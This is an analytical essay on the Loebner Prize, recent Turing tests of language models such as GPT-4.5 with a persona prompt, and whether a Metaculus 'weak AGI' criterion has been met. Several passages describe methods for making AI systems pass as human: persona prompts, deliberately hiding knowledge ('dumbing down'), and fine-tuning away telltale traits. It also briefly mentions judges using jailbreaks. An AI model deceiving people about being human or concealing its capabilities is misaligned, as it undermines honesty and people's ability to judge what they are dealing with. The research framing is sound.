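The 2018 selection round gives a good idea of the standard of the entrants. In July, before the final, the organisers asked 11 programs the same 20 questions and gave each answer up to two points, as Martin records in *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts*. Tutor, a chatbot designed to teach English, came first with 27 points out of 40, and Mitsuku came second with 25.

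Mitsuku did well on small talk. When the organisers asked where one should look for love, it answered, "On the internet." But when they asked for the third angle of a triangle with angles of 90 and 30 degrees, it replied, "Earth is the third planet." Worswick had probably written a rule that responded to the word "third". None of the 11 programs gave the correct answer of 60 degrees.

The last three questions were about Winograd schemas. The first asked whether the program understood them. Uberbot replied that a Winograd schema was "a complicated form of question, designed to confuse people and AI chatbots", which is not a bad description. The organisers then tried two examples:

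- If a chicken roosts with a fox, "they may be eaten". What may be eaten? Mitsuku asked whether this was a riddle and then, "Is it part of a car?" Tutor declined to answer because the question was "only hypothetical".
- The questioner needed the toilet partway through a film because "it was too long", and the program had to work out what "it" meant. Talk2Me answered, "The toilet was too long." Another program, Johnny & Co., recognised that this was a Winograd schema, announced that it would answer at random, and also chose the toilet.

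Only a program called Momo got both right, just after saying that it did not understand Winograd schemas. Its correct answers may have been luck, since it answered the triangle question with "shut up" and came eighth overall.

The selection-round questions were easier to handle than a final because the organisers did not follow up on strange answers. In the final, a judge who noticed a weakness could spend the remaining 20 minutes on it. One judge in the 2008 final opened with "if we shake hands, whose hand are you holding?", according to the University of Reading's *Jabberwacky Transcripts* (2008). The answer is obvious to a person, but a program cannot find it by matching keywords. The 2018 selection round included a similar question, and none of the 11 programs answered it sensibly, including Mitsuku, which replied, "I think about computer programming a lot."

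Programs did sometimes fool a judge. In 2008 the winner, Elbot, fooled three of the 12 judges, but the judges had only five minutes to talk to a program and a human at the same time. The University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011) reports that in 2011, when the conversations were longer, no judge was wrong about any of the four finalists. The university also ran a junior contest, where four schoolboys had only ten minutes for each conversation and still identified the machine every time.

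### Did the contest reward tricks?

Shieber thought the first contest had rewarded "cheap tricks". Weintraub's program often repeated a judge's words with the pronouns changed. When a judge wrote, "Now I think I'm ready for some fun", the program asked why the judge needed to tell it "now you think you're ready for some fun". ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, had used the same technique.

At a press conference afterwards, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later. Shieber pointed out that the rules banned this as trickery. Weintraub then suggested asking the same question several times, which the rules also prohibited.

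Shieber compared Weintraub's choice of topic to PARRY, a program from the 1970s that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts could not tell PARRY from real patients, because they expected paranoid people to give irrelevant answers. A program can benefit from playing any character whose mistakes seem natural. A program called Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled 30% of the judges at a separate event in 2014. Bawagan (2021) explains in *The Turing Test 2.0* that judges could attribute its errors to the boy's age and poor English. Goostman had entered the Loebner contest in 2011 but did not reach the final.

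Shieber also objected to holding such a contest at all. He argued that a prize helps only when its goal is just beyond existing technology. The Kremer prize for human-powered flight, announced in 1959 and won in 1977, was a good example. He then imagined a yearly prize for human-powered flight in 1492. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the wing in a year, so everyone else builds bigger springs, and after 25 years the organisers conclude that there has been little progress in flight. Meanwhile, the research that will eventually lead to aircraft is going on elsewhere and would not win the contest. Shieber wrote that "bigger springs had prevailed" when Weintraub won again in 1992 with much the same approach.

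Loebner replied that the yearly prize solved this problem, because competitors could work on long-term ideas knowing that there would be another contest. He added that a serious effort to fly with springs might have produced better springs for coaches. He said his main purpose had been to develop the Turing test itself, which people had discussed for decades without trying it. He took the title of Shieber's article as proof that people were already learning from the contest.

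Shieber was mostly right about the technology. Worswick was still winning in 2019 with rules he had written by hand, more than 350,000 by Bawagan's count. Large language models came from research outside the contest. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who judged the contest twice, told the BBC that it had not had a big impact on the field, since few academics and no big technology companies took part. Someone did enter Apple's assistant Siri unofficially in 2013, and it came 14th.

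Loebner has the stronger argument about the test itself. Removing the limit on topics and the ban on trick questions dealt with Shieber's most specific complaints, and no program then fooled enough judges to win silver. The contest still rewarded deception. Worswick told Bawagan that he had to "dumb down" Mitsuku each year, because a program that instantly gave the exact population of Norway would reveal itself as a machine. Any test of whether a machine can pass for a human will reward deception, so a very capable system could fail by showing more knowledge than a person would have.

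### How the contest ended

The Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour (AISB), a British academic society, took over the contest in 2014 and planned to hold it permanently at Bletchley Park. Loebner died in December 2016. AISB organised two more finals in the traditional format after his death, but in September 2019 the BBC reported that the prize no longer had any funding.

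AISB (2019) announced that year's event, held at Swansea University from 12 to 15 September, as a "new and extended" chatbot show. Members of the public replaced the usual panel of judges and voted on 17 programs, knowing that they were talking to machines. Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019) reports that Mitsuku won again. No program could have won silver under these rules, because there were no human confederates for the judges to compare it with.

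The loss of Loebner's money is the most likely reason for the change, though AISB presented the new format as a way to reach the public. There was no contest in 2020, which Bawagan attributes to the pandemic. Bawagan still described the contest as annual in May 2021, although the BBC's *Robot Bores* had already called it "now defunct" in November 2020. The pandemic could explain why there was no contest in 2020, but not why there has been none since.

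Nobody seems to have revived the contest. In August 2026 the latest news on AISB's page about the prize was the 2019 result. The closest successor was probably Bot Battle, which Mitsuku's owner, Pandorabots, ran in autumn 2020. Mitsuku, by then called Kuki, talked non-stop for two weeks to a version of Facebook's BlenderBot while the public voted on which seemed more human. Kuki had 79% of about 15,000 votes when the BBC reported on it. Bot Battle was not a Turing test either, because both contestants were bots.

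### How Metaculus has read the criterion

The Metaculus question uses the Loebner silver medal as a standard, but the contest's last event, held four months before the question was written, was not a Turing test. The question must refer to the contest's traditional format, because a program could have won silver only in that format.

Metaculus administrators later said they understood the criterion as "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges", not one whose judges had "no or very little domain knowledge". The date of this statement is uncertain. Forum users have quoted it without a date, and one of them described it as quite old.

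The administrators based this on old transcripts in which the chatbots had to answer Winograd schemas. In 2016 and 2018, at least, those questions came from the round in which the organisers chose the finalists, so they are weak evidence about the judges in the final.

The lists of judges support the administrators better. The 2011 panel consisted of a professor of AI, a specialist in how computers represent knowledge, and two technology journalists. The 2014 judges were two computer scientists, a psychology lecturer and James May, who presented the motoring programme *Top Gear*. "Reasonably well informed" describes these panels fairly well, if it does not require every judge to be an expert on chatbots.

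This reading excludes a test like the one in 1991, with untrained judges and a ban on trick questions. It leaves open the length of the conversations and the number of judges, but the 2018 format could be used for both. A test with 25-minute conversations, judges who know how chatbots tend to fail, and a choice between one machine and one human would be close to what the author had in mind.

Metaculus has also had two separate questions about the silver test. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened in September 2021, two years after the last event. Only five people made forecasts, and their median was July 2031, which could be right only if someone revived the contest. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous when it closed in March 2025. That resolution isn't evidence about whether any AI system could have won the medal, because nobody was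 awarding it.

The other question, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, drew far more interest, with 791 forecasters and a community prediction of 60%. By December 2024 it had closed to new forecasts, but Metaculus had not yet resolved it. It is unclear whether Metaculus has resolved it since, or how. The 60% measures only what forecasters expected, and some of them may have had an easier test in mind than the one the administrators described.

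Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) provides some evidence of this. In October 2025 its 175 forecasters expected a pass in May 2029, more than three years after the deadline for the silver test. Different groups made the two forecasts at different times. But if silver also requires informed judges who are trying to expose the machine, the two tests differ mainly in the length of the conversation.

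## Turing tests of language models since the contest ended

Language models have now passed Turing tests in which a judge compares one machine with one human, as judges did in the Loebner finals. In the best-known of these tests, judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over a real person 73% of the time. But the conversations lasted five minutes, compared with 25 in the Loebner finals, and the judges were students and paid online volunteers, not people chosen for their knowledge of chatbots. Whether the result meets the Metaculus criterion depends mostly on how much those differences matter.

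An earlier mass experiment, the 2023 online game "Human or Not", was easier for the machines. More than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a single partner and guessed whether it was a human or a bot. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that players guessed right 68% of the time overall and 60% when the partner was a bot. Players had no human to compare with the bot, so the game was not much like the silver medal test.

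### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, described their experiment in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They published it again, with a longer test added, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human confederate. The judge saw two chat windows side by side, one connected to the confederate and the other to a machine, and had up to five minutes to question both. The judge then picked the one they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The final data covered 1,023 games. A typical conversation had eight messages, so the judge usually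 sent about four in each window.

The machines were GPT-4.5, the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the older GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Llama with two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. The persona prompt also told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models.

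Both prompts also included information a human participant would know, such as recent news and, for the student games, the current psychology courses. The software delayed the machines' replies according to message length, so an instant answer could not identify them as machines.

The table shows how often judges chose each machine over the human.

| System | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
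| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's rate. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) found a similar effect in *Judging the Judges*, in which students read transcripts of one-to-one conversations. The students took GPT-4o for a human 84% of the time when it was prompted to write informally and make spelling mistakes, but only 30% of the time with a minimal prompt.

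Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if judges chose it as the human at a rate not significantly below 50%. Passing is therefore easier in a small experiment, because chance can explain a larger shortfall. Prolific judges chose GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt in 32 of 76 games, or 42%. That is not significantly below half, so it would count as a pass, although the students had little trouble identifying the same system. The problem is milder for Llama with the persona, whose 45% among students is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 55%.

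GPT-4.5 with the persona does not depend on this rule, because judges in both groups chose it significantly more than half the time.

### Why 73% is a strange result

If judges could not tell a machine from a human, they would pick the machine as the human about half the time. A rate of 73% means that they could often tell the two apart but mistook each for the other, so reversing every verdict would have made them right 73% of the time.

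Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that a machine should never beat humans at this game and that a rate above 50% shows a fault in the experiment. They were discussing an earlier study by Jones and Bergen, in which judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, but their argument applies even more strongly to the 73% rate.

Jones and Bergen reasonably reply that a judge can only compare each side with their own idea of how humans and machines behave, and a machine may fit that idea of a human better than a particular human does. If two people competed, one lively and one terse, judges might well pick the lively one as the human 73% of the time, but that wouldn't show that the terse one was a machine.

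The confederates also had little reason to try hard. The students received course credit, and according to Jones and Bergen the Prolific participants were due $13.75 for about 50 minutes, whatever the verdicts. GPT-4.5 also had detailed instructions for seeming human, which the confederates lacked. Jones and Bergen accept that people might have done as well as the model if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old. The 73% is therefore strong evidence that these judges could not reliably identify GPT-4.5 as a machine, but poor evidence that the model is more humanlike than people are.

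For the Metaculus question, a system that fools each judge 73% of the time would win silver, by fooling at least two of four judges, in about 94% of contests. A perfect imitation of a human, which would fool each judge half the time, would win in 69%. If silver required fooling three judges, the first system would win in about 70% of contests. With its minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 would win in about 45% under the two-judge rule. These estimates depend on Loebner judges being as easy to fool as students and Prolific workers.

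### What the judges asked and noticed

Judges mostly made small talk. In 61% of games they asked about everyday activities or personal details, such as the other side's job, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined judges asking. In 19% the judge asked whether the other side was human.

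Judges were right most often when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model ignore its instructions. Few judges did either. Jones and Bergen could not tell whether these methods worked or whether more skilful judges happened to use them. Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least useful. Models are trained on a lot of writing about falling in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can easily produce more of it.

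When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the style of the language (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Many admitted to a gut feeling. Verdicts based on a participant's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. One judge identified the human because "they didn't know something that any AI should know". Some of ELIZA's successes were similar, because judges expected an AI system to be polite and helpful and took ELIZA's rudeness as a sign of a person.

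The students were better judges than the Prolific workers. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, and they could ask about campus slang or places to have lunch. They still chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over their fellow students in 74 of 107 games.

Rathi and colleagues' study of transcripts suggests that ordinary judges make little use of the chance to ask questions. Judges who held the conversations were right 64% of the time, and people who only read them afterwards were right 60% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. A judge trying to expose a machine should have a much larger advantage over a reader, because the judge can follow up on any answer that seems odd.

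### Longer conversations and better-motivated judges

Jones and Bergen later repeated their experiment with 15-minute conversations, which judges could not end early. They recruited 205 people from Prolific, who each judged two games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 were given the same persona prompt that GPT-4.5 had used. The typical conversation had 22 messages.

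Judges chose GPT-5 over the human in 89 of 150 games (59%), Llama in 84 of 151 (56%), and ELIZA in 16 of 95 (17%). Even with three times as much time, these judges could not reliably identify GPT-5 or Llama.

The extra time may still have helped the judges a little. Llama had the same prompt in both experiments, and the share of Prolific judges it fooled fell from 65% to 56%. That difference could be chance, but if it was real and another ten minutes had the same effect, Llama would fool about 47% of judges in a conversation as long as those in the Loebner final. This crude projection suggests that longer conversations alone would not turn these passes into clear failures.

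Motivation may matter more. Rahimov and colleagues ran a side-by-side test in which the judge and the confederate each doubled their pay, from 50 cents to a dollar, if the judge was right. Both had to pass a short quiz on the instructions, and the conversation lasted five minutes. The judges correctly identified the machine in 27 of 29 games, and in 22 of 31 when it was prompted to act like a real person, with typing errors, slang and sarcasm.

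The same researchers also ran a simpler two-minute test with a single chat window and no bonus. The machine with the human-like prompt fooled 56% of judges in this test, compared with 29% in the stricter one. The format of a Turing test can greatly change the result. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from the bonus.

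The study by Rahimov and colleagues is also weak evidence about the best models, because it tested Llama 3.2 1B, which is about one four-hundredth the size of the Llama model in Jones and Bergen's experiments. A small model could easily fail in conditions where a much larger one would pass.

Rahimov and colleagues describe two other side-by-side tests in which people usually identified the machine. In one, people talked over WhatsApp for about seven minutes and identified ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten. In the other, judges could talk for as long as they liked and identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. Rahimov and colleagues attribute the second result to the longer conversations. However, GPT-4 Turbo was an older model, and the 15-minute experiment suggests that the model and its prompt probably mattered more.

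Some experiments from 2026 have moved further from the Loebner format. In the Turing Hotel, 17 people and 19 language models talked in groups of four for three minutes, and then everyone, including the models, judged who was human. Di Maio and colleagues found that participants still sometimes mistook models for people. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. It had by far the most judges of the recent academic studies, but conversation was only one of its six tasks, which also included captioning images and estimating colours.

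### How the tests compare with the 2018 final

None of these tests matches the last traditional Loebner final. The table compares that final with the three tests closest to it in format. In all four, each judge talked to one machine and one human at the same time.

| | Loebner final, 2018 | Jones and Bergen, short test | Jones and Bergen, long test | Rahimov and colleagues, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
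| Length | 25 minutes | Up to 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Judges | 4 | 284 | 205 | 60 |
| Expertise | Earlier panels included AI specialists and technology journalists | Students and online workers | Online workers | Online workers |
| Incentives | Medal and money for the program's author | Course credit or flat pay | No bonus for a correct verdict | Bonus for judge and confederate if the judge is right |
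| Pass mark | Fool 2 of 4 judges (3 by one account) | Not significantly below 50% | Not significantly below 50% | No fixed mark |
| Best result | No silver medal | GPT-4.5 with persona, 73% | GPT-5 with persona, 59% | Small Llama model with persona, 29% |

The newer experiments are better evidence that a system can pass "reliably" because they produced far more verdicts than the Loebner final. GPT-4.5 with the persona received 254 verdicts from two separate groups of people.

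### The case that models meet the silver standard

The silver medal required a program to fool half of a small panel in a side-by-side conversation, and GPT-4.5 fooled nearly three-quarters of a large one. The Metaculus criterion sets no minimum conversation length and does not mention expert judges. The contest itself was not very strict about expertise, since its 2014 panel included a television motoring presenter. Read literally, the criterion could reasonably be said to have been met in March 2025, when Jones and Bergen published their first results.

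Their survey data give this argument some support. Participants who said they knew more about language models, or who used chatbots more often, were not consistently better at spotting the machine. This suggests that the Loebner judges' greater knowledge should not matter much.

But ELIZA's results suggest that the Loebner judges were harder to fool than the students and Prolific workers, who chose ELIZA over a human 23% of the time. A program that fooled each judge that often would win silver in about 23% of contests with four judges, and if all four finalists were such programs, at least one would win silver about 65% of the time. Yet no program ever won silver, although most of the later finalists were probably better than ELIZA.

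The survey data are also less reassuring than they appear, because people can be interested in chatbots without knowing how to expose one, and a general pool of recruits is unlikely to include many who have practised. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology to find out whether anyone can reliably tell people from machines. They also suggest paying judges for accuracy and letting them practise with feedback.

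Metaculus administrators have interpreted the criterion to require an adversarial test with reasonably well informed judges. On that reading, Jones and Bergen's experiments are not enough. Their judges could be adversarial, but most chatted instead, and the few who tried jailbreaks or nonsense were the most successful. An informed judge would probably use such methods from the start.

Still, a judge can no longer identify the machine with the old contest's trick questions, such as Winograd schemas, because language models answer them easily. An informed judge in 2026 has to look for subtler weaknesses, and these studies don't show how well that works against a model that is trying to pass.

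The lenient reading fits the question's wording, but the administrators' reading better fits the author's choice of a prize that no program had won. The criterion is therefore best treated as unproven rather than failed.

### Knowing too much and writing too well

A model that can hold a human conversation can still fail a Turing test. When judges in Rathi and colleagues' study decided that they were dealing with an AI system, they complained of formality, excessive politeness and overly perfect grammar. Mitsuku's designer had found that excessive knowledge is just as revealing.

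The difference between the two prompts is good evidence that habits of this kind explain many failures. GPT-4.5 had the same abilities with both, but judges chose it as the human 36% of the time with the minimal prompt and 73% with the other. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. That is a limitation, because the minimal prompt told the model its goal, and a person with that goal would not need instructions on how to behave.

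*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the habits. Developers usually train chatbots on people's choices between possible answers. People like an assistant to be patient and thorough, but their own answers are often short, casual or incomplete. Training a model on people's preferences can therefore make it less like them.

Suppose half of all people would answer a question in one line and half would write a paragraph. If training doubles the weight on the paragraphs, the model will write a paragraph two-thirds of the time. Each answer may look human, but the model writes paragraphs more often than people do. In the paper's formula, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(*r*/*β*) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here *r* is how much people like the answer, and *β* controls how closely the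 model must stay to its starting point. If the model began by matching human answers exactly, it will keep matching them only if people like all the answers equally.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on small Qwen and Llama models, using answers that people had written and voted on in online forums. Models trained with extra weight on the popular answers were worse at predicting unseen human answers than models trained on all the answers equally, and stronger weighting made their predictions worse still. Extra weight on unpopular or randomly chosen answers also made predictions worse, so the problem comes from favouring any set of human answers over the others.

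They also tried to undo the effect. Persona prompts improved the models' average style but recovered less of the variation between people, while training directly on human answers recovered the most. These experiments used single answers instead of conversations, so the results can't be used to predict how any model would do in a Turing test. They do suggest that progress in other areas is a poor guide to this criterion, since a newer model may be far better at mathematics and still write in a way that identifies it as a machine.

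### Are persona prompts and fine-tuning allowed?

The Metaculus wording does not exclude either. Loebner contestants built their programs to pass for human, and nobody thought this disqualified them. Jones and Bergen point out that every AI system needs some instruction, and that a language model without any would fail for a trivial reason, such as admitting that it is an AI. A prompt also leaves the model itself unchanged, so a pass with the persona shows what the model was already "able to" do.

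The stronger complaint is that the character, a shy teenager who writes in slang, has an excuse for short answers and gaps in knowledge, much as Eugene Goostman's Ukrainian boy did. Jones and Bergen reply that style alone cannot explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in the next window. Their reply is only partly convincing, because judges relied so much on style and the real person had no reward for winning.

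A longer conversation with a persistent judge is a better remedy than banning personas, which would not solve the problem because any machine that passes has to pretend to be somebody. A judge can accept that a teenager has never heard of a particular composer, but 25 minutes of non-answers and changes of subject would look evasive next to a confederate who was trying to be recognised as human.

Fine-tuning could make the persona unnecessary. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) tried to train models to seem more human, using the transcripts from Jones and Bergen's experiment. They had a language model read each pair of conversations, guess which one involved the human, and give reasons. They reduced the 2,735 reasons to 32 traits that tend to distinguish people from machines. A developer could use this kind of list to train a model to avoid the habits that judges notice.

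But fine-tuning changes the model, and the Metaculus question requires the same system to pass the other three tests. A copy trained to hide its knowledge from judges would still have to do well in mathematics when asked. A prompt is simpler because the user can remove it afterwards.

### Designing a decisive test

A test that settled this criterion would combine the length and format of the 2018 final with the larger samples of Jones and Bergen's experiments. Each judge would have 25 minutes with one machine and one adult confederate, and could ask anything. The system could use any prompt, as long as its developers fixed it beforehand and the judges did not see it.

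The organisers would have to choose the judges carefully. They could let candidates practise against several chatbots with feedback, and keep those who learned to catch a minimally prompted model almost every time. This would give "reasonably well informed" a definite meaning. Judges and confederates would earn a bonus for each correct verdict, as in Rahimov and colleagues' test. A few unannounced games against ELIZA would show whether the judges were paying attention.

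Twenty-five judges with four conversations each would produce 100 verdicts, and the organisers could set the pass mark at 40 before the test began. A perfect imitation of a human would almost always reach that mark, but a system that fooled informed judges only 30% of the time would reach it about 2% of the time. The conversations would take about 42 hours of judges' time and 42 hours of confederates' time, which a university department could easily provide. If the organisers then published every transcript, Metaculus administrators could check how hard the judges had tried.

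## One system for all four tests, and the dispute over resolution

Nobody seems to have published results on all four tests for any single system. GPT-6 Astra is probably the strongest candidate, because no other general-purpose model is known to have got far in Montezuma's Revenge. But Astra seems to have no published result on a Turing test, WinoGrande or an SAT paper. The case that it meets the Metaculus criteria therefore depends on other models' results and on how strictly one reads the word "unified".

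### What counts as one system

DeepMind's Gato, announced in May 2022, is the clearest early example of a unified system. The same neural network could do 604 tasks, including chatting, captioning photographs, playing Atari games and stacking blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind converted words, pieces of images and joystick moves into one format, a sequence of numbered symbols, and trained the network to predict the next symbol. Gato could then predict words after a line of conversation or a move after a screen from a game.

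Gato was not a bundle of specialised programs, since it had no separate game-playing part that could be removed while leaving the chatbot intact. It is less clear that it was unified in the way the question's author described. His examples include a system that reports its progress in words while it plays, and a network that can both chat and play may still be unable to do this. Gato would also have failed the tests themselves, because its conversation was poor and it learned Atari games by imitating specialist agents, which had almost certainly played each game for far more than 100 hours.

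Suppose a chatbot starts a separate program, trained only on Montezuma's Revenge, whenever a user asks it to play. The author wanted to exclude this arrangement. The chatbot could describe the screen, but its explanation of why the explorer had jumped would only be a guess, because the other program made that decision. A simple check is to remove the specialised program and see whether the system can still play.

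General tools are different, because a model that writes a short script to check its algebra is doing something it also does in thousands of other tasks. A model that writes and trains its own game-playing program is a harder case. A judge could reasonably give the model credit for that, but the program's practice would have to count towards the 100 hours, and no specialised agent has clearly passed the game test with so little practice.

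A developer might also make four copies of a model and fine-tune each for a different test. The copies would start out identical, but training would turn them into four different systems, so one system would fool the judges and another would play the game.

Fine-tuning a single copy on all four tests is more contentious. On one forum, a user argued that this would satisfy the wording, because the result would still be one network and could explain its answers. Another user replied that the question's author had picked four very different tests so that only a general system could pass them all, and quoted his phrase "a single system applicable to many problems". The first user is closer to the wording, which excludes a system assembled from parts but not one trained for the tests. Under that reading, though, a developer could satisfy the question with a system that was good at four things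 and not much else.

The same model can also perform very differently depending on the software around it, called a harness. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's harness and nearly 100% with OpenAI's, which let Astra keep its earlier reasoning but did not solve the games for it. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore overstates the harness's role by attributing the higher score to it.

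It makes sense to exclude a harness that supplies an ability, such as finding routes, but to allow one that only gives the model access to the test. The same distinction applies to prompts, such as the persona that helped GPT-4.5 pass as human. A stricter reader could count the harness as part of the "software system" in the question, which would make a model connected to a chat window a different system from the same model connected to a game. Almost nothing could pass on that reading, because every test needs some connection to the model.

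A developer could avoid this argument by using one harness for all four tests. A model that can operate an ordinary computer from screenshots could open the exam as a document, type in a chat window and play the game in an emulator. Astra can probably do this, at least if the game is paused while it thinks. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

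### Which tests each system has passed

In the table, "shown" means a published result meets the criterion as worded. "Not shown" means the published result falls short or leaves a condition in doubt. "Untested" means nobody seems to have published a result, although someone may have tried privately.

| System | Turing test | Winograd schemas | SAT mathematics | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
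| RND (2018) | Untested | Untested | Untested | Not shown: too much play |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Untested | Not shown: 77.7% | Untested | Untested |
| UNICORN (2021) | Untested | Shown: 91.3% | Untested | Untested |
| Gato (2022) | Untested | Untested | Untested | Not shown: learned Atari games from specialist agents |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Not shown: 54% in a simpler test | Not shown: 87.5% | Not shown: 700, but from typed questions | Untested |
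| GPT-4o (2024) | Not shown: 21% | Untested | Untested | Not shown: no points |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | Shown on a lenient reading: 73% | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Shown on a lenient reading: 59% | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Untested | Untested | Untested | Not shown: reached level 3, rooms unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

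Only UNICORN, which specialised in common-sense questions, met a criterion without any dispute over the criterion's wording. GPT-4 has results on three of the tests, more than any other model here, but fell short on each.

The newest and strongest models have the fewest results on these tests, probably because two of the tests are now too easy for developers to bother with. In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and did not mention the SAT. The FrontierMath result makes a good score on SAT mathematics likely, but this remains an inference until someone tests Astra on the exam pages.

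### Mollick's tally

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, posted a tally on X suggesting that only the Atari game was left, and he returned to it in March. The available accounts seem to be machine-written summaries, so his exact wording is uncertain. According to *Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, 2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Loebner-style Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. *The Threshold of Weak AGI* (Smith, 2026) quotes his remark that "the labs could do the funniest thing right now". He presumably meant that a lab could complete the list by having a model play the forty-year-old Atari game.

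The tally combines results from three different models, but the question requires a single system. GPT-3 worked only with text, so it could not have read an exam page or seen a game. If a judge could combine results from separate models, there would be little reason not to include an Atari agent too, and the "unified" clause would exclude nothing.

One of the three credits is also wrong by the Metaculus standard, because GPT-3 scored well below 90% on WinoGrande. The summaries also give the SAT requirement as a score of 75%, but the question requires the 75th percentile. GPT-4.5's credit depends on accepting five-minute conversations with ordinary judges as sufficient.

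Mollick's defenders could reply that later models can do what earlier ones did. If GPT-4 could score 700 in SAT mathematics, a model released three years later surely can, so there is no need to repeat the exam. This argument is convincing for the SAT and the Winograd schemas, because both depend on abilities that have improved steadily.

It is less convincing for the Turing test, where much depends on style. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over a human more often than they chose GPT-5, the newer model. The two models' conversations differed in length, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives no reason to assume that each new model is harder to identify than the last.

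AGI Society, an organisation for researchers in the field, makes a similar point about OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal OpenAI model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not evidence that Astra could have found it. In its own comparison of Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence, AGI Society attributes the evidence on Turing's test to earlier GPT models.

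### Did AI meet the question in spirit years ago?

Some people think AI became at least weakly general well before Astra. They argue that a system is weakly general if it can handle most short intellectual tasks about as well as an educated person, and that GPT-4 or one of its successors could do so. They consider any test those models had not passed a minor detail.

Andy Matuschak, who designs software for learning, called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI". He reasoned that it did at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager on almost any short intellectual task. But he noted that Metaculus has stronger criteria, so he was not arguing that GPT-4 had met them.

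In *Culture War Roundup for the week of June 9, 2025*, the pseudonymous writer BurdensomeCount (2025) made the same claim for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He had asked it to design a Chinese seal for marking the paintings in his collection. It found characters that fitted the sound of his name and were simple enough to carve. It also warned that a seal with only his name might imply he had painted the works, and suggested adding the character for "collection". Another user replied that when he asked Gemini to specify a computer, it recommended motherboards that did not exist and kept doing so after he corrected it.

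Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a *Nature* commentary in which four academics, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argue more formally that AI systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. (Leon Bergen, a linguist, is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran Turing tests with Cameron Jones.) Their argument is about general intelligence, not the Metaculus question.

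A user called Gigacasting came closer to the actual criteria in the comments on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*. He thought AI had met all of them except the Turing test, which he called "beyond trivial", and unification, which he called "somewhat subjective". Someone replied that no system had solved Montezuma's Revenge to the required degree, which was true at the time.

These writers may well be right about intelligence, since a person who could do everything GPT-4 does would not seem less intelligent for being bad at one old video game. But Metaculus scores forecasters on the written criteria, which require a system to pass all four tests.

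### Did Astra complete the list?

If Mollick's tally was right in February 2026, Krug's run with Astra that September could have completed the four tests. This argument assumes that GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test of the required kind, that Astra can do whatever earlier OpenAI models could, and that Astra explored the game within the rules. Nobody prominent seems to have made this argument in full, and Krug doubted that his run met the detailed requirements.

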